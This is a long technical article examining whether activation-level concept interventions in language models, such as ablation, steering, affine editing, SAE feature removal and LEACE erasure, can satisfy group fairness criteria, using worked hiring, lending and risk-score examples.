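# Can concept interventions on single inputs satisfy group fairness criteria?

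## Group fairness criteria and concept interventions: the background

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, bail, a treatment or an interview. The field of algorithmic fairness studies whether such models disadvantage some groups, and what to do about it. Much of the field works with group criteria, which require a statistic, such as the share of applicants accepted, to be equal across groups.

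Concept interventions come from research on the inner workings of language models. A concept intervention changes the numbers inside a model while it processes one input, to remove or alter a single concept, such as the applicant's gender. Because the intervention acts on one application at a time and a group fairness criterion describes a whole population, it is not obvious whether the intervention can satisfy the criterion.

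### The group criteria

Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 if a borrower would repay) and Ŷ the decision (1 if the lender approves). Many models produce a score R between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a decision.

Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions. For any two groups a and b,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The true outcome appears nowhere in this formula, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to it for that reason. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, as long as the approval rates matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, a model that predicted every repayment perfectly would fail. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true outcome:

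Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true-positive rate, the share of good borrowers (y = 1) who get a loan, and the same false-positive rate, the share of bad borrowers (y = 0) who get one. A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion. Equal opportunity requires only equal true-positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

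Calibration within groups concerns the score instead of the decision. For every score r and every group a,

Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

Among people who score 0.7, 70% should repay in each group. Otherwise, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

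A group's base rate, Pr(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration within groups and a score-based criterion similar to equalized odds can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

All these criteria are properties of a joint distribution of group, outcome and decision or score (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*). The model determines only part of that distribution, and the population determines the rest. In an invented example, a lender's model uses only whether an applicant has a steady income. Applicants who have one get a score of 0.8 and a loan, and those who don't get a score of 0.2 and are refused. The scores are accurate, since 80% of people with a steady income repay and 20% of the others would. In Northtown, half of each group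 has a steady income. In Southtown, half of group a has one, but only a quarter of group b does.

| | Northtown, both groups | Southtown, group a | Southtown, group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Share repaying at score 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share repaying at score 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

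The same model meets every criterion in Northtown but only calibration in Southtown. Calibration can also fail without a change to the model. If a factory closure meant that only 60% of group b's steady earners could repay, their score of 0.8 would be wrong, even though the model would still approve the same applicants. The model matters too, since a lender that approved everyone would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds in both towns, though this would benefit no one. A claim that a model satisfies equalized odds is therefore incomplete without a specified population.

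### A concept as a direction

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector v, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. These vectors are the model's activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example from word vectors, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". Adding a fixed gender vector to "king" therefore gives a vector close to "queen".

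Let u be such a direction, scaled to length 1. The inner product ⟨v,u⟩ is then a single number, the component of v along u. If u encodes gender, inputs about men tend to have components at one end of the range and inputs about women at the other. Researchers usually find u by averaging the activations over many inputs of each kind and subtracting one average from the other.

This picture is more reliable in some cases than in others. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is well supported, but each finding holds for one model, one layer, one dataset and one definition of the concept. Studies define even "gender" differently. One tests whether masculine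 nouns map to feminine ones, another looks at stereotypes in sentences about nurses, and a direction that works for the nouns may not work for the stereotypes. Directions for different concepts are also rarely exactly perpendicular, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, so changing one concept can affect another.

A concept can also be readable from a model's activations without having much effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a probe, a simple linear predictor that reads from the activations whether a statement is true. When they removed internal features that the probe relied on but to which the model's own answer was less sensitive, only 6% of the model's True/False answers flipped. Removing equally large sets of features that affected both the probe's prediction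 and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. A direction that predicts gender very well may therefore be the wrong one to edit for fairness, and a failed edit does not prove that gender plays no part in the decision.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Once u is in hand, there are three basic edits.

- Ablation: v′ = v − ⟨v,u⟩u
- Steering: v′ = v + αu
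- Affine editing: v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u

Ablation sets the component along u to zero. Steering adds a fixed positive or negative amount α to it (some steering methods apply a more general transformation). Affine editing sets it to a chosen neutral value b. All three leave everything orthogonal to u unchanged.

Suppose two résumés differ only in the name, and their components along the gender direction are 5 and 1. Ablation sets both components to 0, and affine editing with b = 3 sets both to 3. Steering with α = −2 gives 3 and −1, which still differ by 4. Steering can make a model more lenient or more severe towards everyone, and later layers may respond unevenly to the shift, but it does not remove the group signal because it adds the same vector to every input.

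Ablation and affine editing remove the same information, since their results differ only by the constant vector bu. That constant can matter a great deal in practice, because zero may be a value the model never produces (in the example, the components run from 1 to 5) and can disrupt later layers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that zeroing the race and gender directions left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, while affine editing kept them working with some loss of general ability.

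Representing a concept may also require more than one direction, in which case the projection formula subtracts a component for each. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language processing, traces this technique to 2016 work on word vectors by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

A direction computed as a difference of averages includes everything else that differs between the two sets of inputs. *SteerRM* (2026) gives a non-demographic example, the bias towards Markdown formatting in reward models, which grade other models' answers. The average difference between formatted and plain answers also contained signals about the quality of the content, so subtracting it suppressed those signals along with the formatting signal. Similarly, if the men's résumés in a sample list more years of experience than the women's, the "gender" direction will partly be an experience direction.

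### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to break activations into more specific parts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder computes a list of feature strengths from the activation, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc v + b_enc), v̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

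Here σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. f has far more entries than v has dimensions, and training pushes most of those entries to zero on any given input. Each entry fᵢ is the strength of one direction in activation space, given by column dᵢ of the decoder matrix. An SAE feature is that direction together with its strength. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as female names.

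Ablating feature i subtracts its contribution, v′ = v − fᵢdᵢ. Removing the direction dᵢ instead subtracts the full component ⟨v,dᵢ⟩, which can differ from fᵢ because the encoder calculates fᵢ with its own weights and offset. If the component is 4 and fᵢ is 3, ablating the feature leaves a component of 1. If fᵢ is 0, ablation changes nothing, even where the component is −2. Ablating a feature that activates only on women's names would therefore change only the women's applications, whereas removing a gender direction would change both men's and women's.

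Zero is at least a natural value for a feature, because most features are zero most of the time. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, add that in a well-trained SAE, zeroing a feature amounts to setting it to its average in activation space, which makes it more like affine editing than plain ablation.

The choice of edit affects the results. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the gender mix of results from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, diverged from the mix in the whole set of face photographs. This divergence was 0.114 with no edit. Zeroing gender-related SAE features and rebuilding the image vector from the rest reduced it to 0.061. Removing a single direction, built from the encoder weights of features picked by the same method, reduced it to 0.035. Both edits worsened classification for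 the worst-served group, and zeroing worsened it more. Some of that extra harm may come from the rebuilding, since an SAE never reproduces its input exactly.

### Applied to one input, fitted on many

Each of these formulas takes a single activation and returns another, but u, b and the choice of SAE features come from data on many people. We call these data the edit's fitting population.

Karvonen and Marks's procedure shows both stages. They ran a model on inputs that signal one group and on inputs that signal the other, and averaged the activations for each, which gives r₊ and r₋. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1, which gives u. The neutral value is the midpoint between the two groups,

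b = ½(⟨r₊,u⟩ + ⟨r₋,u⟩).

All of this happens once, and the affine edit then runs on every new input, at every layer and every token (a word or piece of a word), without needing a label for the applicant's group. The edit was fitted on synthetic decision scenarios, but the test cases included real résumés, so the fitting and test populations differed.

A rule that handles one person at a time can satisfy a group criterion. Hardt and colleagues built a corrected predictor that takes a single person's group and original score or decision and returns a new decision, sometimes with a random element. It achieves equalized odds because they choose the rule using the joint distribution of score, group and true outcome. Whether a rule can be made to satisfy a group criterion therefore depends on the information used to fit it. The midpoint recipe uses group labels and activations but no repayment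 records or decisions, and none of its steps is designed to equalize true-positive rates. If those rates come out equal, the result depends on the particular population and model, and it may not hold for another town's population.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who edit race or gender out of a model may want any of three things.

A concept intervention may be meant to hide group membership, so that nothing can recover it from the edited activations. This is the goal of concept erasure, which fits a transformation on data and applies the same one to every input. Most guarantees cover a weaker property called linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. The method LEACE achieves linear guardedness on the data to which it is fitted.

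One possible goal is that the group signal does not affect decisions. The test is to change only that signal, usually a name, and see whether the decision changes. The average change in the decision is called the counterfactual gap. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of invariance under individual fairness because it compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person, rather than comparing two groups.

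Or they may want to equalise a statistic between groups, which is what the group criteria demand.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. Shan and Mueller reduced a model's stereotypes about professions by ablating SAE features, but the model recognised the race and gender associated with names as well as before. Karvonen and Marks likewise set out to neutralise the influence of race and gender on hiring decisions, and state that they did not try to erase the concepts.

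The lender in Southtown has a counterfactual gap of zero because its model does not use names, yet it approves 50% of one group and 25% of the other. A model can also satisfy demographic parity while individual applicants are still approved or rejected because of their group. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that this can happen when a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, and the two biases cancel in the totals.

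## Theory: why ignoring the group need not equalise the groups

The lender in Southtown never used names, so a concept intervention would have had nothing to remove. Many models, however, do respond to the group signal. Suppose an intervention on such a model stops the signal from affecting any decision and leaves everything else in the model unchanged. Real interventions fall short of this, but the ideal case separates the limits of ignoring the group from the faults of a particular intervention.

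### An example with 200 applicants

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. Group a has 60 applicants with strong CVs and 40 with weak ones, while group b has 30 with strong CVs and 70 with weak ones. In both groups, 80% of applicants with strong CVs and 20% of those with weak CVs would be good workers. The employer's model accepts everyone with a strong CV, plus a random half of the group a applicants with weak CVs. It therefore accepts 80 people from group a and 30 from group b, a selection gap of 50 percentage points.

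The group signal affects only the 110 applicants with weak CVs. Their chance of acceptance is 50% if they appear to belong to group a and zero if they appear to belong to group b. The counterfactual gap is this difference averaged over all 200 applicants, or 110/200 × 50 = 27.5 percentage points.

A perfect ablation removes the preference and leaves the rule "accept strong CVs". The counterfactual gap falls to 0, but the selection gap falls only to 30.

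| | Group a, before | Group b, before | Group a, after | Group b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 80% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| True-positive rate | 92.9% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 63.2% |
| False-positive rate | 63.6% | 9.7% | 27.3% | 9.7% |
| Good workers among those accepted | 65% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The true-positive rates differ because good workers in group b more often have weak CVs. The ablated model accepts the good workers with strong CVs, who are 48 of 56 in group a and 24 of 38 in group b. It still fails demographic parity and equalized odds, although accepted workers are now equally likely to be good in both groups.

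The ablation removed the preference for group a's weak CVs, which accounted for 20 points of the selection gap. The remaining 30 points come from differences between the two groups' CVs.

Ablation can also widen a gap. Suppose the model had instead accepted every strong CV and 30 of group b's 70 weak ones, chosen at random. It would accept 60 people from each group and satisfy demographic parity, but there would be a counterfactual gap of 23.6 points in group b's favour. Ablating the group signal would bring the counterfactual gap to zero and create a selection gap of 30 points.

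### What has to match between the groups

Let p(x) be the probability that the model accepts someone with features x, such as a strong CV. A model that ignores the group uses the same p(x) for everyone, so its selection gap is

Suppose a model predicts Ŷ = 1 with probability p(x) for an input x, regardless of the group A. The difference in positive prediction rates between groups a and b is then Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) = Σₓ p(x) [Pr(x | A = a) − Pr(x | A = b)], which can be nonzero when the two groups have different distributions of x.

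An intervention can change p(x) but not the bracketed term, which describes the applicants. In the example, the formula reduces to 0.3 × (p(strong) − p(weak)), or 30 points when the model accepts all strong CVs and no weak ones. If the edited model also accepted a quarter of the weak CVs in each group, the gap would be 22.5 points, and the counterfactual gap would still be zero. Two edits that remove the same information can therefore leave different selection gaps. A model that ignores the group could close the gap completely only by ignoring the CVs too and accepting strong and weak ones at the same rate.

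Similar reasoning gives a condition on the population for each group criterion. A model that ignores the group is guaranteed to satisfy a criterion only if the population meets the corresponding condition. Otherwise, it might still satisfy the criterion by coincidence.

| Criterion | What must be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The mix of features among all applicants |
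| Equalized odds | The mix of features among people with the same true outcome |
| Calibration within groups | The chance of a positive outcome for people with the same features |

For calibration, the score must also equal that chance. The invented applicants meet only the calibration condition.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that even a score that captures each person's risk exactly will produce different error rates when the groups have different distributions of risk. It argues that equalising the rates often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of the other as low-risk.

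### Sex-blind risk scores

Now the example changes in one way. A strong CV still means an 80% chance of being a good worker in group a, but only a 60% chance in group b. A model that uses the group can correctly give applicants with strong CVs a score of 0.8 in group a and 0.6 in group b.

After a perfect ablation, all 90 people with strong CVs must get the same score. Since 48 + 18 = 66 of them would be good workers, the best single score is 73%, which is too low for group a and too high for group b. No single score is right for both groups, so the ablation destroys the calibration the model had. The edit may not produce 73% either, because that figure weights the groups by their numbers of strong CVs. The midpoint recipe of Karvonen and Marks would give 70% if the score varied linearly with the group component.

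Losing calibration can still help the disadvantaged group. If the employer hires anyone with a score of at least 70%, the original model accepts all 60 strong applicants from group a and nobody from group b. The ablated model also accepts 30 people from group b, which halves the selection gap. However, the employer then hires people it would have turned down if it had known their true chances.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without using the defendant's sex. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and this two-point difference held across the range. A judge who relied on the score alone would detain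 some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk.

Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it made the assessments more accurate, though it did not rule on whether the practice violated equal protection. Ablating sex from a model that used it accurately would produce the same kind of error, although COMPAS itself involved no ablation. The danger depends on whether sex adds predictive information to the other features. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers can safely leave out a characteristic that adds none.

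In the longer journal version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) divide fairness definitions into those that limit disparities and those that limit the effect of protected characteristics on decisions. They argue that both kinds typically lead to strongly Pareto-dominated policies, where another policy would do better on all the decision-maker's goals.

### Treating similar people similarly

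A perfect ablation guarantees equal treatment only for people who are identical apart from the group signal. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a more demanding principle. They assume a measure d(x,y) of how different two people are for the task at hand. If M(x) is the probability of accepting person x, then for every pair of people

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x,y).

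Under this principle, two applicants' chances of acceptance may differ by no more than the distance between them, so applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Even this does not guarantee demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that it guarantees only that the gap in selection rates between two groups is no larger than the earthmover distance between them, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's.

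One way to prove this limit is to match each member of group a with a member of group b, splitting people into fractions if the groups differ in size. Within each pair, the acceptance probabilities differ by at most the distance between the two people. The selection gap is the average of those differences, so it cannot exceed the average distance. Since this holds for every pairing, the gap is at most the smallest average distance any pairing can achieve, which is the earthmover distance. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that obeys the principle produces a gap of exactly that size.

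Suppose the distance between a strong and a weak CV is 1, and the distance between two CVs of the same quality is 0. The best pairing of CVs across the two groups matches 30 strong CVs with strong ones and 40 weak CVs with weak ones, which leaves 30 strong CVs from group a to match with weak ones from group b. The average distance is 0.3, so the selection gap can be as large as 30 points, and the rule "accept strong CVs" produces a gap of that size. If strong and weak CVs were only 0.5 apart, the limit would be 15 points.

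The principle therefore ensures parity only between groups that are already alike. Dwork and colleagues give an example with loan advertisements in which the groups differ. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and a low-credit cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Showing the better offer only to the high-credit cluster treats similar people similarly, but the offer reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. Requiring parity as well as the principle would mean treating almost everyone the same, regardless of their credit.

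Their solution is to keep the principle within each group and relax it between groups. Another option is to change the distances so that the strongest members of the disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other, on the view that unequal opportunities have hidden some of their potential. Both approaches require knowing who belongs to which group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues make a related point about corrections applied to a finished model's predictions. If the predictions depend on the group, a correction that makes them independent of it must use the group, except in trivial cases such as rejecting everybody.

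### Proxies

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a person's group. Postcodes are proxies where neighbourhoods are segregated. CV strength is a proxy in the hiring example, because guessing "group a" for every strong CV and "group b" for every weak one would be right for 130 of the 200 applicants.

It is hard to know where to stop when removing proxies along with the group signal. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) notes that even legitimate features usually correlate with race to some extent, so a model cannot be completely blind to it. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a strong correlation does not make a feature illegitimate, giving education in hiring as an example. Legal definitions of a proxy tend to depend on whether the decision-maker intended it as a substitute for race or sex, which helps little when a model has learned its own features.

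Some proxies are used to discriminate deliberately. Until the 1960s, American officials used literacy tests, which did not mention race, to keep Black citizens from voting. A bank could do something similar by judging applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If people of different races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the bank's scores would be calibrated, and swapping the race on an application would not change its score. The bank would still turn away creditworthy people who live in poorer areas. A zero counterfactual gap and good calibration therefore do not rule out deliberate discrimination.

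Ferrara describes a test that is sensitive to proxies. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions. If the second model beats chance, the groups count as unequally treated. The rule "accept strong CVs" would fail, because the contributions reveal who had a strong CV, which predicts the group correctly 65% of the time. Whether that failure is a problem depends on whether CV strength is a fair basis for hiring, which the test cannot determine.

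### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) ask what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group all along, with all the consequences for their schooling, work and so on. This is a deeper change than swapping the name on the person's application.

Answering this requires a causal model, a set of equations for how the group A and some background factors U, such as talent, produce the observed features X. The calculation has three steps: infer U from what is known about the person, change A to another value a′, and then work out the new features and the new decision. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible a′,

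Pr(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The left side is the decision's actual distribution, and the right side is its distribution if the same person were in the other group.

Suppose members of group b have fewer strong CVs because they have less access to good internships. Some rejected applicants from group b would then have had strong CVs if they had been members of group a, so "accept strong CVs" is counterfactually unfair even though its counterfactual gap is zero. The two terms are easy to confuse. Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments with randomized names as changing one aspect of race, such as perceived race.

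A predictor is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it uses only features that group membership does not affect. Few observable features qualify. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives an extreme case, in which a university knows applicants' race, test scores and age, and race is causally connected to test scores but not to age. A policy that satisfies this type of causal definition would have to admit students by age alone.

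The alternative is to estimate the background factors, and that may require using the group. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In the simplest version, X = A + U is the preference for red cars, where A is 1 for that group and 0 for others, and U is both aggressiveness and accident risk. A prediction based only on X overestimates the group's risk, but one that also uses A can calculate U as X − A, and is fair.

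Ablating race from the fair predictor would make it unfair. Suppose two drivers, one from each group, both have U = 1. Their values of X are 2 and 1, and the fair predictor gives both a risk of 1. If an affine edit replaced A with a neutral value of 0.5, the predictions would become 1.5 and 0.5, because the predictor was using race to correct for the proxy X, which the edit leaves in place. Whether this correction is fair depends on the causal assumptions. If owning a red car caused accidents, a regression on X and A would no longer be counterfactually fair.

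Kusner and colleagues also used data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. A predictor that left out race and sex still gave different predictions when they simulated a change of race, because race affected admission test scores and earlier grades in their causal model. It was still closer to counterfactual fairness than a predictor that also used race and sex. The two predictors designed to be counterfactually fair were slightly less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the predictor that left out race and sex. These results depend on the causal model being correct, which even experiments cannot fully verify.

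### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals, but under some conditions it has consequences for groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are practically equivalent.

One half of the argument assumes that the background factors are independent of the group. If everyone in group a were moved to group b, counterfactual fairness would require the distribution of their decisions to stay the same. Because the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, the people who moved would also have the same distribution of decisions as the real group b. Groups a and b must therefore have the same distribution of decisions, which is demographic parity.

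In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, accepts this argument for the simplest causal graphs but points out that it fails when features are associated with the group for other reasons. Suppose the employer recruited group a at selective universities and group b at an open jobs fair. Changing an applicant's group would not change their CV, so "accept strong CVs" would be counterfactually fair but still have a selection gap of 30 points.

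Even where the argument holds, the result may be unwelcome. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, largely because women applied to more competitive courses. This is a standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals disappears or reverses within the subgroups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this case if nothing confounds the causal relations, so an admissions office that ignored sex completely could fail both criteria. Kusner and colleagues offer a variant that permits effects along paths judged fair, such as a free choice of course, and therefore does not require equal admission rates.

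In the other half of their argument, Rosenblatt and Witter argue from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. They take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the background factor, and define a new predictor that returns this factor. Changing the group does not change the background factor, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair by construction.

Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it one, and gives a counterexample. Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution in each group, and the predictor is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score exceeds their group's mean. The predictor has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Someone 2 standard deviations above their group's mean would have an expected position of 2ρ in the other group, where ρ is the correlation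 between the scores a person would get as a member of each group. If ρ is 1, they stay at 2 and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, their expected position falls to 1, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. ρ cannot be estimated from any data, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter state that they choose the causal model themselves, and their theorem is correct given that choice. But an employer cannot choose how group membership affected its applicants' lives, so for real decisions Silva is right that equal selection rates do not establish counterfactual fairness.

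### Causal settings in which the criteria coincide

Counterfactual fairness can correspond to demographic parity or to other group fairness criteria. Anthis and Veitch (2023) showed in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that which criterion it corresponds to depends on how the group and the recorded outcome came to be associated.

- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity, because the features that race does not affect have the same distribution in every group.
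- **Selection on the outcome.** Sick people are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are richer people, and the dataset contains only people who had tests. Wealth and illness become associated in the data even if they are unrelated in the population. The matching criterion is equalized odds, because the association disappears among people with the same outcome.
- **Selection on the features.** A bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. Here the match is with a form of calibration that requires people who receive the same prediction to have the same rate of positive outcomes in each group.

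The recruitment version of the hiring example belongs to the last type, which is why the ablated model passed only the calibration test.

To check the theorem, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial group to a dataset on adults' incomes and simulated each kind of bias. They trained a predictor on the features and the group, calculated its prediction for each person as a member of each group, and averaged the two predictions, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. The gaps between the groups, in percentage points, were as follows.

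| Simulated bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the features | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each case the predictor almost exactly satisfied the expected criterion and missed the other two. The averaging step closely resembles affine editing. If a model's output varied linearly with the group component, setting that component to its population average would give the same predictions as averaging. In this case, removing the group signal from individual inputs satisfies a group criterion.

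The assumptions are strong, however. Nothing must cause both the group and the other variables, and causal effects must not cancel out by chance. The association between group and outcome must be "purely spurious", meaning that once the group is known, only features that the group does not affect help to predict the outcome. The internship example breaks this condition, because group membership affects the CVs and the CVs predict performance. Real datasets can also combine several biases. If the police recorded crimes unevenly and the data covered only people selected on their features and group, counterfactual fairness would not be equivalent to any of the three criteria.

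## Theory: what concept erasure guarantees about group statistics

If concept erasure worked perfectly, nothing in the edited activations would predict the group, not even proxies such as CV strength. Every decision computed from those activations would then be independent of the group, so the model would satisfy demographic parity. But the best-understood methods guarantee only linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the group from the activations better than a constant guess.

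### LEACE's theorem

Let v be the activation and A the person's group. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that the following four statements about a population are equivalent.

- The activations are linearly guarded: no linear predictor of the group has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- The average activation is the same in every group.
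- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the group.
- Every linear score wᵀv + c has the same average in every group.

A convex loss is a penalty whose graph never bends downwards, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

The proof is short for two groups, coded A = 1 and A = 0. Suppose both have the same average activation μ. A linear predictor's average prediction for each group is then its prediction at μ. Under a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction (Jensen's inequality). The predictor therefore does no better than a constant predictor that always outputs this average prediction.

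Now suppose instead that no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy. That constant gives everyone a probability q of having A = 1, where q is the share of people who do. At this point, the slope of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights is −Cov(v,A). If any coordinate had a nonzero covariance with the group, a small weight on it would reduce the loss, so every covariance must be zero. And because

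Cov(v,A) = q(E[v | A = 1] − E[v]),

zero covariance means equal group averages. The statement about scores follows because the average of a linear score is the score of the average activation.

### The transformation

An edit of the form r(v) = Mv + b changes the covariance with the group from Cov(v,A) to M Cov(v,A). It therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when M sends that vector to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which destroys all the information in the activations. LEACE uses the edit that moves the activations least, in average squared distance:

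r(v) = v − W⁺QW(v − μ).

For two groups, the calculation has three steps.

1. Subtract the overall average μ and multiply by the whitening matrix W, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Apply Q, which keeps only the component along the direction W Cov(v,A). In the whitened space, this component contains all the linear information about the group.
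3. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtract the result from v.

Ablating the difference between the two group averages also makes the averages equal, but it usually changes the activations more than LEACE does. In a four-point example from Belrose and colleagues, ablation moves the points by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. Karvonen and Marks's method divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This usually turns the direction away from the difference between the averages, so their edit doesn't necessarily make the averages equal.

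LEACE needs group labels only for fitting. If the label is available for every input, subtracting the average of the person's group and adding the overall average is enough, and is an even smaller edit.

### Equal average scores are not equal decisions

Belrose and colleagues call the last statement in their theorem "statistical parity", which their appendix defines as E[f(v) | A] = E[f(v)] for every linear f. This makes the average score equal across groups, whereas demographic parity requires each group to have the same share of people scoring above a threshold.

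The lender in Southtown shows the difference. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the activation contains two numbers, an income signal (1 for a steady income, 0 otherwise) and a name signal (1 for group a, 0 for group b). LEACE replaces the name signal with a constant. Because income is correlated with the group, it also subtracts 0.125 from the income signal for group a and adds 0.125 for group b.

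| | Group a, steady income | Group a, no steady income | Group b, steady income | Group b, no steady income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Income signal before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Income signal after | 0.875 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The average signal is now 0.375 in both groups. But a lender that approves everyone above 0.5 still approves 50% of group a and 25% of group b, as before. Only a threshold that approves everyone or no one equalises the rates.

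A lottery would achieve demographic parity. If each applicant's chance of a loan were 0.8 times the edited signal plus 0.1, the lender would approve 40% of each group, because the chance is a linear score. But a steady earner would have an 80% chance with a group a name and a 100% chance with a group b name. The original lender ignored names, so the lottery introduces a counterfactual gap of 20 percentage points.

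The same problem arises with smooth distributions. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with variance 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. Then 15.9% of the first group and 30.9% of the second exceed a threshold of 1. At a threshold of −1 the advantage reverses, with 84.1% of the first group and 69.1% of the second above it.

### Loss and accuracy

A yes/no decision can be used to guess a person's group. If the groups are equally large and everyone above the threshold of 1 is guessed to belong to the group with the wider spread, and everyone else to the other, the share of correct guesses is one half plus half the selection gap, or 57.5%. This is better than chance even though the scores are linearly guarded, because linear guardedness only covers convex losses, and the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

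Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, used this connection to bound the selection gap. If the groups are equally large and no linear classifier guesses the group correctly more than ½ + ε of the time, the selection gap of any linear yes/no classifier is at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear classifier guesses the group correctly 51% of the time, the gap is at most 2 percentage points. They state the bound as 4ε because they add the gap in rejections to the gap in approvals.

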